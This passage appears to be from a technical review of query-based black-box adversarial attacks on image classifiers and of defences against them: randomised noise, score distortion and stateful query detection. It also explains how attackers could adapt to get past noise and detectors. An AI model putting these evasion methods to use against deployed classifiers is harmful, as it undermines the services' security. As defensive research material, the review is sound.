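The choice of images also affects the results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept only images that the network labelled correctly at least 75% of the time from random 22-pixel crops. These crops are much smaller than any used in the attacks, so the selected images have unusually stable labels. They probably also lie further from the boundary than average. With the same input noise, PopSkipJump needs more queries on images closer to the boundary, so the selection probably understates how many queries an attack on input noise would need on a random sample. Its effect on the comparison of distances is less clear.

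Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested no images larger than those in CIFAR-10, though Xie and colleagues had designed their defence for images of 299 by 299 pixels. Larger images may help the defender because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a high-resolution image can tolerate more noise per pixel value before its content becomes unrecognisable. The defender could then use a higher σ for the same loss of accuracy, which would raise the number of queries and might also move the boundary further. But PopSkipJump's formula predicts that a given reduction in the information per label multiplies the queries by the same factor at any image size. Only tests on larger images could show which effect matters more.

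All the defences were also added to an already trained network. Further training on noisy images, which Qin and colleagues had tried, changes the network as well as the noise, so it could move the decision boundary substantially.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility of these attacks will depend greatly on the noise level, because PopSkipJump can need orders of magnitude more queries on a noisy classifier than on a deterministic one to reach the same distance. They hope that the method will also work on sets of classifiers or on human judges. At one answer a second, a person would need about five hours for the 17,900 queries of the label-flip experiment and more than 11 days without a break for a million.

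## What randomised defences gain when queries are limited, 2022 to 2026

PopSkipJump compensates for noise by making extra queries, so limiting queries should show how much protection a randomised defence gives. Zimmer and colleagues tested the attack under such a limit. Strong input noise stopped it on most CIFAR-10 images but greatly reduced clean accuracy. The attack also did badly without noise, which makes the results hard to interpret. Newer label-only attacks are far more effective against deterministic classifiers, but there is little evidence on how well these attacks handle noise.

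### PopSkipJump with 20,000 queries

Zimmer and colleagues surveyed 18 query attacks published between 2018 and 2021 and chose PopSkipJump because it was the only one designed for probabilistic classifiers. They allowed it 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 40,000 on ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it found a misclassified image within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original, or 21 on ImageNet. Each test used 100 images that the undefended network labels correctly.

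The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for Gaussian input noise. The third column is a rough estimate of how many of the 100 images the noisy network would classify correctly without an attack. The estimate is the noisy network's clean accuracy divided by the undefended network's 95%.

| Input noise σ | Clean accuracy | Right without an attack (estimate) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% | 47% |
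| 0.02 | 94% | 99% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 86% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 68% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 38% | 33% |

Qin and colleagues ran their main tests with noise of σ = 0.02. Noise at that level raised robust accuracy by only six points, while σ = 0.05 raised it by 24. The noise alone would account for about 14 of the 29 failures at σ = 0.05, so the attack probably added only about 15. Robust accuracy fell again with still stronger noise, because the network made so many mistakes even without an attack.

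Random cropping did little on CIFAR-10. Crops of 25 to 29 pixels gave robust accuracies of 33% to 39%, below the 41% that the undefended network scored in the same tests. A 22-pixel crop reached 49%, but clean accuracy fell to 67%. Cropping and noise both helped more on CIFAR-100. Noise of σ = 0.05 raised robust accuracy from 15% to 46%, but lowered clean accuracy from 60% to 46%.

### An attack that failed without noise

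The most surprising result is in the first row of the table, where PopSkipJump failed to fool an undefended network on 47 of 100 images. With a permitted distance of 3, it should have succeeded on nearly every image. HopSkipJump, which behaves almost exactly like PopSkipJump when there is no noise, reached a median distance of 0.13 with the same number of queries in tests by Chen and colleagues.

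One possible reason is that PopSkipJump's final image may lie on either side of the boundary. If Zimmer and colleagues tested that image as it was, even a good attack would fail about half the time. However, this explanation does not fit CIFAR-100, where, without a defence, the attack failed on only 15% to 17% of images.

On ImageNet, the attack failed on 97% of images with no defence active, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well noise defends. Robust accuracy fell as the noise increased, to 79% at σ = 0.1, which Zimmer and colleagues attribute to noise flipping labels more easily when there are 1,000 classes. The fall in clean accuracy from 81% to 68% would account for about 16 of the 21 failures per 100 images at that noise level, so the attack again contributed very little. Its sampling radius may be the reason. On an ImageNet image, the formula √d/100 gives a radius nearly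 four times the distance to the original, and test points that far away would carry little information about the boundary nearby.

PopSkipJump's query formula also suggests that the attack should have done better against noise. At a distance of 3 on CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.05 makes each batch 26 times larger for the usual accuracy, so 20,000 queries are enough for about four iterations. HopSkipJump's median distance was already 0.56 after about five iterations. The noise may have moved the boundary, but the shift in the earlier example of a ball-shaped region was only about 0.4, which is too little to put most images out of reach at a distance of 3. A run with ten times as many queries would have helped to show whether the attack was held back by a shifted boundary or by too few queries.

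The small number of images also adds uncertainty. With 100 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, or 14 for the difference between two independent tests. Sampling error could therefore easily explain the rise from 47% to 53%, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 47% to 71%.

### Noise only when the classifier is unsure

Zimmer and colleagues' main proposal is to apply randomness only when the classifier's confidence is low. The classifier first computes its probabilities without noise. If the highest probability, its confidence, is at least a threshold τ, it returns the label. Otherwise, it adds noise to the image or crops it, then classifies the result. The defence never acts at τ = 0 and almost always acts at τ = 1.

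They give two reasons why this should cost attackers more than ordinary users. Training rewards a network for giving the right class a probability close to 1, so most clean images get high confidence. On CIFAR-10, 90% of correctly labelled images had a confidence above 90%. An attacker, on the other hand, has to find the boundary, where the confidence can be at most one half. (Their formal statement covers the whole binary search, but their proof concerns only the crossing point. The search starts and ends its line in regions where the network is usually confident.)

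For noise of σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the threshold had the following effect:

| Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 54% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 1 (noise on every image) | 82% | 71% |

A threshold of 0.8 recovers nearly all the clean accuracy and appears to keep about half of the gain in robustness. Zimmer and colleagues describe this setting as 29 points more accurate on clean images, and one point less robust, than constant noise of σ = 0.07. But constant noise of σ = 0.05 is better than σ = 0.07 on both measures.

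The largest gain in robust accuracy over the best constant noise with a clean accuracy of 94% was nine percentage points, from 53% to 62%. The same set of results shows that chance could easily produce such a gap. With τ at 0.3 or 0.4, the noise hardly ever acts on a ten-class network, so the 12 tests at those thresholds were nearly repeats of one experiment, yet their robust accuracies ranged from 42% to 52%. The 62% was also the best result from many settings, and the neighbouring thresholds gave 56% and 55%.

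The evidence from CIFAR-100 is stronger. Cropping images to 27 pixels when confidence was below 0.6 raised robust accuracy from 17% to 37% and lowered clean accuracy only from 60% to 58%. A 26-pixel crop at the same threshold gave the same figures. Cropping every image, even by the smallest amount tested, reduced clean accuracy to 53%.

Sampling error does not explain everything, though. Zimmer and colleagues also tested SurFree, an attack for deterministic classifiers, against JPEG compression, a deterministic defence. On CIFAR-100, at the mildest compression, robust accuracy was 85% at τ = 0.97, 49% at τ = 0.99 and 85% at τ = 1. These three classifiers are almost identical, so sampling error on 100 images should not cause swings of 36 points. Something in the attack or its setup was probably unstable.

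An attacker who knows about the threshold can get around the defence in two ways. The first is to push the final image slightly past the boundary, to where the undefended network gives a wrong class a confidence of at least τ. The noise is off there, so the defended network returns that wrong label every time. The second is to place the test points outside the noisy strip around the boundary. With the S-shaped curve that PopSkipJump assumes and τ = 0.8, the noise switches off at a distance of 0.35/s from the boundary, where s is the slope. The strip is therefore narrow on a network with a steep slope, and test points with a large enough sampling radius would mostly fall outside it and get exact labels. Zimmer and colleagues did not adapt the attack in either way.

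### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training did much better against PopSkipJump than any of these defences. At a clean accuracy of 91%, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 83%, compared with 43% for selective cropping. Another network, whose owner can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness after training, scored 77% at a clean accuracy of 88%. Cropping was a poor choice of randomised defence for CIFAR-10, so this comparison overstates the gap. Selective noise reached 64% at a clean accuracy of 87%, which is still below both networks.

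Randomness still has the advantage of needing no retraining, and later experiments with noise inside the network suggest that the two defences also work together.

Two other networks in the comparison contain noise of that kind. Robust accuracy was 98% for the one with Gaussian noise on its weights and 20% for the one that adds noise before each convolutional layer. Their clean accuracies were about 84% and about 91%, respectively. Both were trained with the noise in place, so the result probably depends more on how the training went than on whether the network contains noise.

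### Noise inside the network

A defender can also add noise to the hidden layers of a network without retraining it. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise at every query to the output of a layer near the end of the network. The attacker's changes enter at the input and the noise enters later, so the defender can choose a layer where the noise has more effect on the attacker's comparisons.

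Their theorem concerns a score-based attacker who tries a small random step and checks whether the margin, the true class's score minus the highest other score, went up or down. Noise can make the margin appear to move the wrong way. If the margin changes roughly in proportion to small steps, the formula in their proof simplifies to

chance of misjudging the step = arctan(r)/π, where r = √2 × (defender's noise / attacker's step) × G.

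G is how steeply the margin changes with the hidden layer's values, divided by how steeply it changes with the input's. For noise on the input, G is 1, which leaves essentially the noise ratio that Qin and colleagues studied. The attacker misjudges 3% of steps when r = 0.1, 25% when r = 1, and 47% when r = 10, which is close to guessing.

A high G does not help by itself, because noise in a sensitive layer also causes more mistakes on clean images. Nguyen and colleagues compared layers at noise levels that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount, and found that deeper layers of VGG19, a 19-layer network, still performed better. G also tended to rise on this network as an image moved towards the boundary, so the noise disrupted the attack most where the attack needed precision. The rise was small on ResNet-50.

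A similar argument, though not a full theorem, applies to attackers who see only labels. Such an attacker often checks whether a new direction reaches the boundary sooner than the best one so far, by testing it at the distance where the best one reaches the boundary. If the new direction is only slightly better or worse, the noise determines the answer. This explains why single comparisons go wrong, but not how many queries an attacker would need to correct them.

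The theory also assumes that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, an image that fools the original network also fools the randomised one in most draws of the noise. By their account, the defence therefore disrupts the attacker's search but does not move the decision boundary.

### Results against RayS and Sign Flip

Nguyen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset and allowed an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.05. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the final image in most of nine further queries, so a single random error was not enough. The table gives the accuracy under attack. ViT is a transformer, unlike the other two networks. With noise, accuracy on clean images was 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 71% to 77% on ImageNet.

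| Dataset and network | Attack | No defence | Input noise | Hidden-layer noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | RayS | 0.1% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| | Sign Flip | 20.5% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | RayS | 0.0% | 8.1% | 15.4% |
| | Sign Flip | 6.4% | 86.0% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | RayS | 0.1% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| | Sign Flip | 1.0% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT | RayS | 1.7% | 41.3% | 41.0% |
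| | Sign Flip | 9.7% | 70.3% | 70.1% |

Moving the noise into the network made no consistent difference against these attacks. It helped somewhat against RayS on VGG19 but hurt against Sign Flip.

The choice of attack mattered far more. On CIFAR-10, the same noisy network kept 86% accuracy under Sign Flip and 8% under RayS. Because an attacker can choose RayS, the defences should be judged by the lower figure, and by that standard both kinds of noise mostly failed on CIFAR-10. The exception was the ViT on ImageNet, which kept 41% accuracy under RayS, more than half of its clean accuracy.

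White-box tests support the view that the decision boundary stayed close to the images. With noise in its hidden layers, VGG19 kept only 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. The noise was slightly weaker than in the Sign Flip test, but small changes that fool the network clearly existed for most images, and Sign Flip did not find them even though it was allowed larger changes.

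Neither RayS nor Sign Flip repeated its queries or adjusted to the noise in any other way. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated queries with score-based attacks and found that they made the attacks much stronger. Against VGG19 on CIFAR-10, Square with 1,000 queries reduced accuracy to 30.6% under input noise and 61.0% under hidden-layer noise. With ten repeats at each point and 10,000 queries in total, accuracy fell to 3.2% and 23.1%. Five repeats helped Square even when the total stayed at 1,000 queries. They did not report results for RayS with repeated queries, which would be the natural next experiment.

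Hidden-layer noise and adversarial training worked better together than either did alone. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after 1,000 queries by Square was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both. Like the figures for Square without repeats, these may fall if the attacker averages the results of repeated queries.

### Attacks that need fewer queries

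Attacks on deterministic classifiers now need far fewer queries, mainly because newer ones build on RayS. RayS raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. It starts with all signs equal, flips them in large blocks and then in smaller ones, and keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer. It measures the distance to the boundary with a binary search of about ten queries.

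Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, noticed that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better, not the distance. Their attack tests both directions at the same strength. If only one fools the classifier, the attack keeps that direction. Otherwise it lowers the strength if both succeeded, or raises it if both failed, and tries again. The best strength to try is one at which each direction has an even chance of success. Exactly one then succeeds half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts on average, or four queries. In practice, the version of the attack that aims for this strength needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

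Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, this version succeeded on 99.3% of images and used an average of 686 queries, compared with 1,244 for RayS. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% of images within 10,000 queries.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier starting point with an attack called DPAttack. DPAttack chooses its first signs from the patterns of coarse and fine detail in the original image, which takes no queries. It then flips whole runs of identical signs instead of cutting the image into equal blocks. The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet images for the same network and limit. TtBA is a recent attack that, like HopSkipJump, estimates the boundary normal.

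| Query budget | HopSkipJump | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 10.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 32.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack needed a median of 39 queries at the largest budget. It also fooled Google's commercial image-labelling service on every image tested, using an average of 19 queries, which would cost about three cents at the prices quoted earlier. A limit of a few thousand queries, which would have stopped the Boundary Attack, would not stop an attack that needs so few.

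These figures apply to ℓ∞ distance, which suits attacks that change every pixel value by the same amount. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 19, far above the limit of 5 that Byun and colleagues used. For ℓ2 distance, attacks still need thousands of queries. Xu and colleagues sped up the search for the best direction with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Against a Swin Transformer, their attack reached an average distance of 7.21 after 10,000 queries, compared with 10.64 for HopSkipJump. Drawing test directions from 9,408 dimensions instead of the image's 150,528 reduced their attack's distance to 3.99.

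### What noise would do to the newer attacks

None of these three papers reports a test on a randomised classifier. Wang and colleagues attacked only undefended networks. Xu and colleagues tested attacks against adversarial training and MIMIR, another training-time defence. Liu and colleagues tested attacks against adversarial training and a detector of repeated queries.

Adversarial training greatly limited both attacks. Within 1,000 queries, the version of DPAttack in the table succeeded on 48.5% of images against an adversarially trained ImageNet network and 21.0% against one for CIFAR-10. ADBA did slightly worse, at 45.0% and 20.0%. So the new attacks use fewer queries to find a close adversarial image when one exists, but adversarial training can move the decision boundary so far away that there is none to find.

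As published, ADBA would probably perform poorly with wrong labels, because it relies on a single answer to each query. One wrong answer can replace the best direction with a worse one, or record a strength at which the direction does not work. The attack then tests all later directions at that strength, and most of them fail. It also stops as soon as the recorded strength is within the permitted limit, so a wrong answer can end the attack with an image that does not fool the classifier. At a flip rate of 5%, an attack of 686 queries would get about 34 wrong answers.

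The attacker might be able to repair the attack simply by accepting a wrong label only if three further queries also return a wrong label. With 5% flips, an image that the classifier normally gets right would return four wrong labels in a row about once in 160,000 attempts. The check at most quadruples the number of queries, to around 2,700, and in practice the increase is smaller because most queries return the original label and need no check.

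The same repair should work against weak Gaussian input noise. For a straight boundary, an image has an even chance of passing four times in a row if it lies about one standard deviation σ beyond the boundary. With σ = 0.02, that is an ℓ2 distance of 0.02, which is tiny compared with a total change of up to 19. RayS, which held up well in the tests by Qin and colleagues, makes similarly large changes. This calculation doesn't cover noise that moves the boundary, and it doesn't explain why the ViT kept 41% accuracy under RayS. The noise may have moved the boundary, or wrong answers from the classifier may have misdirected the attack.

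Using fewer dimensions should also help attacks that estimate the normal, and it should help more with noise than without. Suppose the attacker draws test directions from a subspace with one-sixteenth of the dimensions, as Xu and colleagues did with the Swin Transformer, and this subspace captures half of the normal's squared length. PopSkipJump's formula then implies that the attacker needs about one-eighth as many queries on a sharp, noise-free boundary. With strong input noise and the same sampling radius, the attacker needs about 1/64 as many, because each test point also moves further along the normal and its label becomes more reliable. PopSkipJump draws from all dimensions, so its query counts may be well above what an attacker needs.

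Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with an attack that randomises its own queries and has a provable success rate. They report that DPAttack achieved the same success rate with smaller changes and far fewer queries. Both attacks had to evade the detector of repeated queries, so the test does not show how either would handle random labels.

As attacks come to need fewer queries, a defender who relies on a query limit has to add more noise. DPAttack needs a median of 39 queries, so if a service allows 1,000 per image, noise would have to multiply that number by more than 25 to stop the attack on half of the images where it otherwise succeeds. Doubling the number of queries would be enough against an attack that needs 1,000 without noise.

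## Randomising scores and remembering queries, 2019 to 2026

Some defences leave the classifier's labels unchanged. One group alters the scores reported with the labels, which misleads score-based attackers but not decision-based ones. Another stores past queries and looks for near-duplicates, which can expose either kind of attacker. Detection also makes noisy labels more useful, because noise forces attackers to make more queries, which gives the defender more chances to catch them.

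### Three ways to disturb the scores

A score-based attacker typically keeps a small change to the image if it shrinks the true class's lead over the runner-up. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) disrupts this by multiplying all the logits by a random number m, drawn anew at every query, for example uniformly between 0.5 and 1,000. The larger m is, the more confident the classifier looks, so the reported lead varies randomly between queries whatever the attacker does. Like a change of softmax temperature, this never alters the order of the classes, so clean accuracy stays the same.

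The defence by Dashtbani and colleagues lowered the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 100% to 43% within 10,000 queries. Input noise of σ = 0.02 lowered it only to 79%. In a separate test, averaging ten repeats at each point raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 43%, and averaging 100 repeats raised it to 73%. Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that their defence provides genuine robustness rather than just delaying the attack, but the result with 100 repeats suggests otherwise.

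The attacker may not need to repeat queries, because the same m multiplies every logit and so cancels out of any ratio. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the lead is half the gap between the first class and the third, whatever the value of m. An attacker who can see the scaled logits could therefore try to shrink this ratio, which reaches zero at the same boundary as the lead. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but did not test this attack.

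An attacker cannot average away a fixed distortion, but may be able to exploit its pattern. AAA, a deterministic defence from 2022, makes the reported lead rise and fall in a wave so that the attacker gets stuck in a dip. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it by making the attack reverse direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised the Square attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke AAA in much the same way and proposed a less regular distortion. They divide the possible leads into intervals, each 6 units long in their main experiments, and cut each interval into thin strips. In every other strip the reported lead rises with the true one, and in the strips between it falls. With their settings, four true leads would produce these reports:

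| True lead | Reported lead |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | 0.96 |
| 2.6 | 1.02 |
| 2.5 | 3.55 |

An attacker who gets from 3.0 to 2.8 appears to have made enormous progress. The next real improvements then look like setbacks, so the attacker rejects them and gets stuck.

On an ImageNet network, the Square attack reduced accuracy to 1.6% without the defence and to 72.3% with it. The most successful of four attack tactics, which sometimes accepts steps that appear to set the attack back, reduced accuracy to 60.9% with the defence. But it only reduced accuracy to 58.1% without the defence, so it is a weak attack and its failure is little evidence of how strong the defence is.

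Fu and colleagues' formulas imply that an attacker who knows the settings can tell which kind of strip a report comes from, contrary to what they argue. In the first interval, reports from rising strips are always above 1.8 and those from falling strips are always below it. A report of 0.96 must therefore come from a falling strip, and the true lead must be (1.8 − 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that calculates new probabilities for each query, so that the gradient an attacker would infer points as far as possible from the true one, while limiting the total change. If this changes the top class, the defence swaps the two probabilities to restore it. Square's success rate within 1,000 queries fell from 99% to 31% on CIFAR-10, and from 98% to 34% against a transformer on ImageNet.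 Each prediction takes about 15% longer with the defence.

Again, there is little evidence of how well the defence resists adaptive attackers. Two modified versions of Square succeeded on 24% and 30% of images against the same transformer, less often than the ordinary version. One of them averages the answers to repeated queries, which does not help here because the distortion is fixed.

### The same labels for every query

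None of the three groups tested a decision-based attack. Dashtbani and colleagues say their method is not effective against such attacks, and Fu and colleagues say theirs "neither helps nor harms". A small three-class example shows why by applying Random Logit Scaling to three images, each closer to the "dog" side than the one before.

| Image | Logits for cat, dog, fox | True probabilities | m | Reported probabilities | Label |
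|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.5 | 51%, 31%, 19% | Cat |
| B | 1.6, 1.4, 0 | 49%, 41%, 10% | 3 | 64%, 35%, 1% | Cat |
| C | 1.4, 1.6, 0 | 41%, 49%, 10% | 0.5 | 38%, 42%, 19% | Dog |

Image B is nearer the boundary than image A, but its reported probability of "cat" is higher, so a score-based attacker would wrongly reject the move from A to B. A decision-based attacker gets "cat", "cat" and "dog" with or without the defence. HopSkipJump uses nothing but these labels. If it drew the same random directions, it would make the same queries in the same order and return the same adversarial image. The same is true of any defence that preserves the top label, however much it changes the numbers. (If the service drew its label at random from the reported probabilities, the labels would be noisy again. That would be softmax sampling with a temperature of 1/m.)

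A score-based attacker can therefore always ignore the scores, and may do better that way. Square succeeded on 49% of ImageNet images against Random Logit Scaling on a ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. ADBA, which uses only labels, succeeded on almost every image against an undefended ResNet-50 at the same limit. Dashtbani and colleagues focus on score-based attacks because, they say, decision-based ones need thousands of queries instead of dozens. DPAttack shows that this is no longer true for ℓ∞ distance. At best, these defences protect a service as well as returning only labels would.

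### Looking for near-duplicates

Query attacks submit hundreds of slightly different copies of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each user's recent queries and comparing every new one with them. A neural network first turns each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking images. These lists take less storage than whole images, and they stay similar when an image is slightly rotated. If the average distance from a new query to the nearest stored ones is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The number of accounts needed to finish an attack then measures how difficult it is.

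Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 training images would trigger a false alarm. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would have 1,000 false alarms a day. They also point out that detection cannot stop attackers who prepare an adversarial image on their own network and submit only the finished image.

According to *Blacklight* (2020), this first detector worked only on small images and deleted its stored queries after each alarm. It therefore caught only a small share of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to attackers with many accounts. The Blacklight detector instead rounds the pixel values, computes fingerprints of short runs of pixels and compares them with a store shared by all users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences differ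 mainly in how they extract features for comparison, and that Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%.

Those results did not hold once attackers adapted. OARS, a 2023 attack method, uses the service's rejections to estimate how similar two queries can be without being rejected, then spaces its queries just far enough apart. To counter such attacks, *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whole groups of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so an attack produces a large connected tree while unrelated images remain scattered. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a neural network then checks their shape.

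The table gives their results for this method, for Blacklight, and for PIHA, another fingerprint detector. Most rows are averages over six attacks and up to four image collections.

| Measure | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| False alarms in a mixed stream | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms on video frames | 32% | 24% | 0.23% |
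| Success rate of OARS attacks | 78% | 88% | 4% |

For HopSkipJump, the new method detected between 89% and 99% of queries, depending on the images. The video test matters because honest users also submit near-duplicates. A detector that rejects a quarter of video frames would be useless for many services, even if it rarely rejects unrelated photographs by mistake.

The storage needed grows in proportion to the number of queries. Li and colleagues keep the 20 most suspicious groups in memory, move the rest to disk and delete everything once a day. Checking a query took between 2 and 15 milliseconds.

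The classifier's confidence in the original class also tends to drift as an attack proceeds, whereas across similar but harmless video frames it mostly goes up and down without a pattern. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use this difference in a two-stage detector. The first stage collects similar queries using a loose threshold and some secret randomness. Once it has at least 15, the second stage tests whether each confidence value depends on earlier ones. The detector reads these values inside the service, so it also works against attackers who receive only labels.

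The detector caught all the HopSkipJump queries in the test and at least 98% of the Boundary Attack's. Its false-alarm rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6% on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues define this rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it is not comparable with the 0.04% in the table. The detector needed about 7.5 megabytes for fingerprints and up to 17.9 megabytes for stored confidence values.

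OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack failed on all 20 images from each collection. With so few images, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The results also seem to depend heavily on the setup. OARS with HopSkipJump never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in this test, but it succeeded 82% of the time in the test by Li and colleagues.

### When extra queries matter

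Noise makes attacks longer, but how much this protects a service depends on whether the service caps queries, charges for them or monitors them. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who stops just before being detected and waits for the service to delete its stored queries, which it does daily. This attacker can make about 20 queries a day. The table compares this limit with the Google Cloud prices mentioned earlier. It also shows the effect of noise that makes an attack ten times longer, as σ = 0.01 should do to PopSkipJump on a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 1.

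| Queries without noise | Price | Time under monitoring | Price with noise | Time with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (DPAttack, median) | Free | 2 days | Free | 19 days |
| 1,752 (HopSkipJump, median) | $1 | 87 days | $25 | 2.4 years |
| 6,721 (average in tests by Li and colleagues) | $9 | 333 days | $99 | 9 years |

The factor of ten is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for DPAttack. It shows that, with or without noise, price alone is a weak obstacle for someone who wants to alter a single image. Monitoring is a much stronger obstacle, and noise could strengthen it further.

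Noise may help most against the shortest attacks. The query provenance method needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, roughly as many as DPAttack used against Google's image-labelling service. Some attacks on CIFAR-10 escaped detection because they finished within ten queries. Noise that doubled the length of such attacks would cost the attacker almost no extra money, but it would give the detector enough queries to work.

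### How noise and detection might interfere

An attacker who deals with noise by submitting the same image repeatedly and taking a majority vote is especially easy to detect, because identical images have identical fingerprints. Dashtbani and colleagues make this point about their own defence.

PopSkipJump rarely repeats a query exactly, because it uses most of its queries to test new directions. The attack would still be easy to detect, since its queries are all slightly altered copies of one image.

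An attacker can make the copies less alike by taking larger test steps, which also reduce the effect of noise. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, OARS needed changes several times as large as PopSkipJump's to get past Blacklight on CIFAR-10. At that size, PopSkipJump's formula implies that input noise of σ = 0.01 would raise the number of queries by only about half, instead of tenfold. An attacker who got past the detector might therefore have avoided most of the noise's effect as well.

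The boundary's curvature limits this strategy. For an adversarial image at a distance of 1, the test points would already be about 0.8 from the boundary point. The combined protection therefore depends on how large the attacker's steps can get before the estimate of the normal becomes useless. This protection could be much smaller than the product of what the two defences provide when measured separately.

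A noisier classifier could even make some attacks harder to detect. Lee and colleagues included copies of one image with independent random noise among their harmless test sequences, and their detector flagged none of them. PopSkipJump estimates the normal from batches of almost exactly such copies, and these batches get longer as the classifier gets noisier. Within a batch, the classifier's confidence has no trend to detect. The detector might still catch the attack during its binary searches or when it moves to a new boundary point. But Lee and colleagues inserted only the first 50 queries of each attack into their main test, and for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the first binary search alone takes about 26, so their results give little evidence about the long batches that follow.

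If the detector records confidence values after the defender has added noise, any remaining trend is also harder to see. A defender could avoid this by running the classifier a second time without noise, but this would double the computation.

None of the noise or detection papers described here measures the two defences together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say that their detector can be combined with any other defence, but they combined it with a form of adversarial training. Fu and colleagues treat detection as a separate problem because it limits the number of queries. A direct test would run PopSkipJump against a noisy classifier behind a detector, let the attacker adjust the test steps, and count the accounts or days needed for each adversarial image.
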